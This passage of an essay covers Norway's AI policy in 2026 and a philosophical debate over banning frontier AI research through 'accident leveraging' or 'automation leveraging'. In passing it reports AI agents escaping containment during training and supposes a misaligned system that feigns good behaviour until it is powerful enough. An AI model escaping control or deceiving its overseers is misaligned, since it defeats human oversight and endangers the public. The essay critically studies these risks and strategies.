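Two of Mofoss's arguments come close to Sterri's 2022 worries about income and meaning. Mofoss argued that people outside the labour market should not face shame, and that society must think harder about how they can find meaning without a job. He also said that unions could not rely on resistance alone and should help decide how employers introduce AI and share the gains. Mofoss's optimism depends on unions keeping their influence as AI spreads, and Sterri had doubted that they would.

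The oil comparison is strongest on timing and ownership. In 1971 foreign companies had most of the expertise, and Norwegian politicians decided early that the state should control the oil and that the country should build its own industry. Mofoss credits Norway's relative success to the broad political agreement behind those decisions. The AI commandments do not yet have such agreement, because a think tank commissioned them and parliament has not adopted them.

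The comparison is weaker on control, because Norway has less control over AI than it had over oil. The oil lay under the Norwegian continental shelf, so a company that disliked the terms could not drill for it elsewhere, and it would still be there if politicians took another year to decide. Companies can train AI models in almost any country with enough electricity and chips, and they will not wait for Norway. The state controls a narrower but valuable set of resources: health records and other public data, power and land for data centres, and its own purchases. Mofoss concedes that a single Nordic country is unlikely to build a leading AI laboratory, but he thinks several together could develop capable models and common standards.

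The oil commandments were also mainly a plan for benefiting from a resource. They covered pollution and the flaring of gas, but not the climate effects of burning the oil abroad. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would likewise reach far beyond the country that built the system, so a policy modelled on oil could achieve its aims without reducing that danger.

The commandment on foreign policy is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because it would have Norway work more closely with its neighbours, the EU and international organisations. Under three others, the state should promote security and protect models and infrastructure according to their importance. That would help against sabotage, and against dependence on foreign suppliers, which Langsikt considers a serious vulnerability. But none of the ten commandments is to test the safety of the most powerful models or limit their development.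 They are still compatible with Sterri's support for a ban on frontier research, since Norway could use ordinary AI widely while opposing the most dangerous work.

Sterri is also not known to have signed any Norwegian proposal between 2024 and 2026 on safety testing, the AI Act, an AI treaty or how the sovereign wealth fund should treat AI companies. The fund would be an obvious subject for him because it owns shares in many of the world's largest technology companies and could vote at their annual meetings.

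### A change of course in 2026

The government moved much closer to Langsikt's 2023 agenda in September 2026, amid the wave of warnings from AI researchers. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an international appeal during the UN's high-level week. Støre said companies should have internal controls and inspections, and be able to stop dangerous development and warn others about it. He also said countries should agree on common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), the signatories included the president of the European Commission and the leaders of many EU countries, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

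Støre compared AI to nuclear technology and praised the IAEA for making the world safer, as advocates of an AI agency had done in the proposals Langsikt cited in 2023. The appeal was more modest, since Støre described inspections that companies would carry out themselves, whereas IAEA inspectors come from outside and count physical material. He acknowledged that progress depended heavily on China and the United States, and would not say whether the UN or regional bodies should take the work further. Stubb said the choice was to compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he preferred cooperation.

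At home, the government decided to replace its AI strategy from 2020. Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* that the new digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, explained the decision by saying that the technology was very powerful and developing very fast. Officials then invited experts and organisations to a meeting about the new strategy, which will also cover AI safety. Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the government would also use their advice to follow up the appeal, and that Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, welcomed a Norwegian initiative on international control.

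In November Micaelsen announced that the safety of frontier AI would be Norway's main priority when it chairs the Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027. At the same meeting, the region's ministers adopted a statement about relying too much on a few digital providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Both steps fit what Mofoss had asked for, but also what many others were asking for by then. Braathen, a master's student in economics, went further in *Jeg er bekymret. Jeg tror ikke vi tar farene ved KI nok* (2026), calling for Norway to build a full AI safety institute.

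On 13 November 2026, almost three years after the submission, the ministry appointed an expert group to assess what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). The group, led by OsloMet professor Olav Lysne, is the nearest equivalent to the official commission that Langsikt had requested. Jørgenrud (*Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen*, 2026) reported that the government was taking even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology that escapes control completely.

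Langsikt had wanted a commission to study misuse, accidents and structural effects together, and to work through scenarios for future AI. Official commissions in Norway often take a year or more, while Lysne's group has less than four months, until 1 March. But the government has said it will use the group's advice in the new AI strategy and a revised national security strategy.

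## Should advanced AI research be banned, and could job losses bring a ban about?

None of the measures the Norwegian government had announced by late 2026 would stop a company from training a more powerful model. Sterri and Peder Skjelbred discuss how to stop such training in "Automation and Its Discontents", a 2025 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They must have finished it late that year, because they cite a working paper from November. They argue only briefly that advanced AI is dangerous, relying mostly on other philosophers, and focus on what could give a ban enough support to pass and to last.

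They use the word "ban" broadly, to include temporary moratoria that give researchers time to make AI safe, and they write that reliable alignment and control would be much better than a blanket ban. They also start from a cautious premise, that humanity *may* need more than gradual reform and technical safety work. Sterri has therefore not committed himself to stopping AI forever.

### How preventing accidents could backfire

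Sterri and Skjelbred are responding to *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which appeared in the same journal in June 2025. The three philosophers describe four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research and enforces the ban, which they call a cultural plateau.
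- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy us.
- Dangerous systems exist, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is lost only if all four safeguards fail. The probability of that is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who gives every safeguard a 50 percent chance of working gets a 6.25 percent probability of doom. With a 10 percent chance each, the probability is about 66 percent, and with 90 percent it is 0.01 percent. The method works out what follows from a person's guesses but provides no way to tell whose guesses are right.

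The multiplication also shows how safety work could backfire. If better monitoring raises the chance of catching dangerous systems from 50 to 60 percent and nothing else changes, the probability of doom falls from 6.25 to 5 percent. But the monitoring might also prevent accidents that would have frightened people into a ban. If that lowers the chance of a ban from 50 to 30 percent, the probability of doom rises to 7 percent. With these numbers, the monitoring increases the probability of doom if it lowers the chance of a ban below 37.5 percent.

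Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a story. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and by 2040 the laboratories have built a system that gets around the technology and destroys humanity. The story assumes that the loss of a city would have led to a ban and that the ban would have held. They admit that the effect is hard to estimate and does not mean people should let any particular accident happen. They recommend that people who take a ban seriously look beyond accident prevention to "accident leveraging", which means using accidents to win support for a ban.

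They think accidents could help overcome two obstacles to a ban: governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity, and each country or company fears that its rivals will carry on if it stops. A frightening accident might settle the argument about danger and give governments an obvious capability to ban together. It would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to prevent with a small adjustment. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no government has banned them. They acknowledge that none of their successful examples has held back a technology for a thousand years.

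### Why not rely on accidents?

Sterri and Skjelbred find the backfire argument appealing. They add that the techniques developers use to align models have arguably also made the models useful enough to sell, and so may have sped up development. But they doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They consider doing so closer to terrorism than their own proposal is.

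In a published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne denied that they had supported causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They wanted people to make better use of accidents that happen anyway. This answers the comparison with terrorism but is less convincing about allowing harm. In the original article, they had written that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before a product's release, and that liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Preferring a rule partly because it prevents fewer accidents is close to allowing them.

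Relying on a warning shot also has practical problems. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault they know how to fix, and after a nearly fatal one it may be too late to regain control. Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem is that no warning shot may come at all. A misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so the first serious accident could be one that humanity doesn't recover from.

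By 2026, some people were treating certain events as warnings. Kræmer and Rønning (2026) reported in *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* ("AI chiefs fear the development") that Tore Wig, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, had pointed to AI agents that escaped during training from the systems meant to contain them. Morten Goodwin agreed with much of what Wig said but thought people were giving the agents human qualities. He said developers had built the agents to try to hack, and that they succeeded when someone set them to do so. He may well be right, but explanations like his can also make an accident less alarming.

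### From lost jobs to an enforced ban

Sterri and Skjelbred would use anger over rapid job losses instead, a strategy they call automation leveraging. They expect it to work roughly like this:

1. AI quickly replaces workers in many sectors, or workers come to expect that it will.
2. Many of them can't find new work soon. Some need retraining, and others give up because AI may take the new job before they are ready for it.
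3. Unions join forces with people worried about extinction. Employers' organisations and small businesses may do the same if automation threatens them financially.
4. Workers in many countries demand that their governments sign and enforce a global ban on frontier research.
5. Governments freeze AI at a level where it cannot threaten more jobs, which also keeps out the systems that could threaten humanity.

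Companies would find it harder to pass off mass unemployment as a glitch, and labour movements can mobilise far more people than AI safety organisations can.

The plan depends on AI taking jobs quickly. If the losses are gradual, new sectors can absorb the workers and governments can placate them with small concessions. People who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves for not having learned new skills. Sudden losses hit many people at once and give them a common cause.

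Sterri and Skjelbred conclude from this that, in the short run, supporters of a ban may have reason to back faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and transfers like a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. In 2022, Sterri had presented a universal basic income as something workers would need.

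People may become angry about AI even without mass unemployment. *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force* (Acemoglu, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) reports that students booed speakers who talked about AI at several American graduation ceremonies in May 2026, although it was not clear that AI had reduced the total number of jobs. This fits the idea that expecting job losses can be enough to make people angry, but booing a speaker takes far less commitment than organising a movement.

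The step from workers' anger to a ban on research is the weakest in the argument. Workers lose their jobs because employers use AI, so they would naturally demand compensation or limits on its use. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves consider it dangerous to ban only the use of AI, because research would continue. A government could also offer a generous basic income, which would give many workers less reason to insist on a ban.

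Even if the labour movement won a research ban, its interests would differ from those of people worried about extinction, because a perfectly aligned system can take just as many jobs as a misaligned one. Sterri and Skjelbred see part of this problem and warn that a labour-led ban might stall alignment research or cover it too. They hope unions would let that research continue, so that governments could lift the ban once it was safe to do so. They suggest that AI may by then threaten neither humanity nor employment, but they don't explain why safer AI would leave more people in work.

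### What would it cost workers?

Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy "at the very least, ethically dubious" and defend it only as less objectionable than accident leveraging. Business ethics usually allows firms to replace workers with machines as long as they follow basic procedures, such as giving proper notice. People accept this largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run.

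But a firm that installs a machine wants cheaper production and loses nothing if its former workers find better jobs the next day, whereas a campaigner following this strategy needs those workers to stay angry. Many philosophers think it is worse to use people's suffering as a means than to cause it as a side effect. The appeal to long-run benefits is also weaker when the aim is to stop the technology before most of them arrive.

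They could answer that extinction would be worse for the workers too. This answer is strong if the danger is great and the strategy is likely to work, but they estimate neither probability. They also say that they take the goal of human survival for granted and do not give a complete moral case for any strategy.

Mass unemployment could even increase the risk of catastrophe. Sterri and Skjelbred describe three ways this might happen:

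- More skilled people who have lost their jobs may be willing to use AI for atrocities.
- Fascist or authoritarian movements may gain support, which would make international cooperation on a ban less likely.
- Tension within and between countries may raise the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

They acknowledge these dangers, saying that society needs enough automation to alarm workers but not so much that it falls into chaos or authoritarian rule. They thought that speeding up adoption could be the right policy for quite some time, because businesses had been slow to adopt AI. That may have been a reasonable judgement about 2025, but no one controls the pace of automation well enough to stop at the right point. Authoritarian parties would also compete for the same angry voters.

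Sterri and Skjelbred object to the obvious alternative, slowing automation down, because it is difficult to build a coalition against AI before workers feel clearly threatened. They also fear that investors would keep funding research during a ban on use, while trying to get around the ban or turn the public against it. When the ban ended, much more capable models would arrive all at once, without gradual testing in the real world, and cause even more sudden unemployment. This is a good argument against a complete ban on use, but a much weaker one against a tax or stronger job protection, which would slow the spread of AI while still letting people learn from using it.

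Sterri and Skjelbred also recognise that people who have done nothing to prevent job losses, or have hastened them, will struggle to win the trust of the affected workers and organise them. The AI safety community would therefore have to divide the work, with some members accelerating automation and others building alliances with unions. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether this could be done without becoming publicly known, which would defeat the plan. They have published the idea in an open-access journal, so union leaders already have reason to be suspicious of new allies from the AI safety community.

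Safety advocates could avoid much of this by only supporting workers who are already organising, without speeding up job losses or opposing benefits. They would have nothing to hide but would give up some of the speed and hardship that the original plan relies on.

### Would the backlash come in time?

AI could become dangerous long before it causes mass unemployment, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model without waiting for employers to reorganise work around it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that training such models requires enormous investment, and that companies have to launch products along the way to convince investors that further spending will be profitable. If they are right, rapid automation may come before AI threatens human survival.

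Developments in 2026 weakened this reply. The leading laboratories had stronger models than the ones they released, so a model could become dangerous inside a company before any employer could buy it. In June, Anthropic warned of signs that the most powerful models were starting to improve without human help, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Anthropic advarer* ("Anthropic warns"). By November, Anthropic had crossed the safety threshold that Wold described. A system that automates AI research mainly threatens the jobs of AI researchers, who are too few to form a mass movement.

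The reply has some merit, because AI companies still release products and need money. But investors pay for *expected* profits, so they may finance a model years before it replaces anyone. Revenue from today's products can also fund a far more powerful system that stays in the laboratory. Workers can act on expectations too, but they would have to win an enforced global ban before the laboratories built something dangerous, which is much harder than raising money.

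Sterri and Skjelbred's two claims about investors are also in tension. When they argue against a ban on use, they expect investors to keep funding research until the ban ends. When they argue that the backlash will come in time, they expect investors to stop funding companies unless they keep showing that their products can make a profit. Dangerous research can advance faster than automation if investors are patient, but if they are impatient, slowing automation would also slow the research, which weakens the case for letting workers suffer. Investors might wait out a ban they expected to be short, but then they might also wait a few years for a laboratory with nothing new to sell.

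### History and borders

Cappelen and colleagues doubted the plan for other reasons. They quote a sentence that is not in Sterri and Skjelbred's published article, so they were probably answering an earlier draft. They knew of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. The best counterexample they found was New Jersey, where a law inspired by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. That ban costs the state little and works even if no other state copies it, whereas a ban on frontier AI would be far more expensive and would need many countries to take part.

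They also questioned whether unrest in one country could change policy in another. If European workers won a ban, the United States and China could continue, and their faster economic growth would tempt other countries to leave any agreement. In the published article, Sterri and Skjelbred rely on a shock that hits workers everywhere, or that workers in slower countries see coming. Such a shock would help in democracies with strong unions, but much less in China, which does not allow independent trade unions.

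Rapid automation could also make a ban harder to achieve, because the more businesses depend on AI, the harder it is to remove. Cappelen and colleagues were unsure whether this outweighs the extra public support. The problem is smaller if governments only freeze further research and let businesses keep the systems they have. Even then, companies that had profited from one generation of AI would have the money and motive to lobby for the next.

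### The campaigns for a pause

Others had called for a pause or a ban without relying on unemployment. In March 2023, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful AI (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. Sterri and Skjelbred's broad use of "ban" would cover both proposals.

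Sterri is not known to have commented publicly on either text, in Norwegian or English, and it is unclear whether he signed them. The closest known remark he has made in Norwegian is his suggestion in his SINTEF talk that the state might stop particular dangerous projects, which is a much smaller step than halting frontier research everywhere.

In 2026 the idea of slowing AI gained powerful supporters, including some who run AI companies. Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development. It said companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules others could verify. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Wig told Kræmer and Rønning that he wanted governments to regulate AI companies,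 because companies in such an intense race could not be expected to regulate themselves. He thought the end of human civilisation was unlikely, but said that a person with a 10 percent chance of getting cancer in the next year should take that risk seriously.

That month the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and repeated his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His bill with the congressman Greg Casar would outlaw systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown commands. The penalties would match those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.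 In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary also called for a ban, citing the threat of extinction and Britain's control over its own future.

These proposals relied mainly on the fear of losing control of AI, not on job losses. They show that a ban can reach mainstream politics without the labour uprising Sterri and Skjelbred describe. But a bill in one country is far from an enforced international ban, and Sterri and Skjelbred could still be right that warnings from experts and politicians won't be enough to bring one about.
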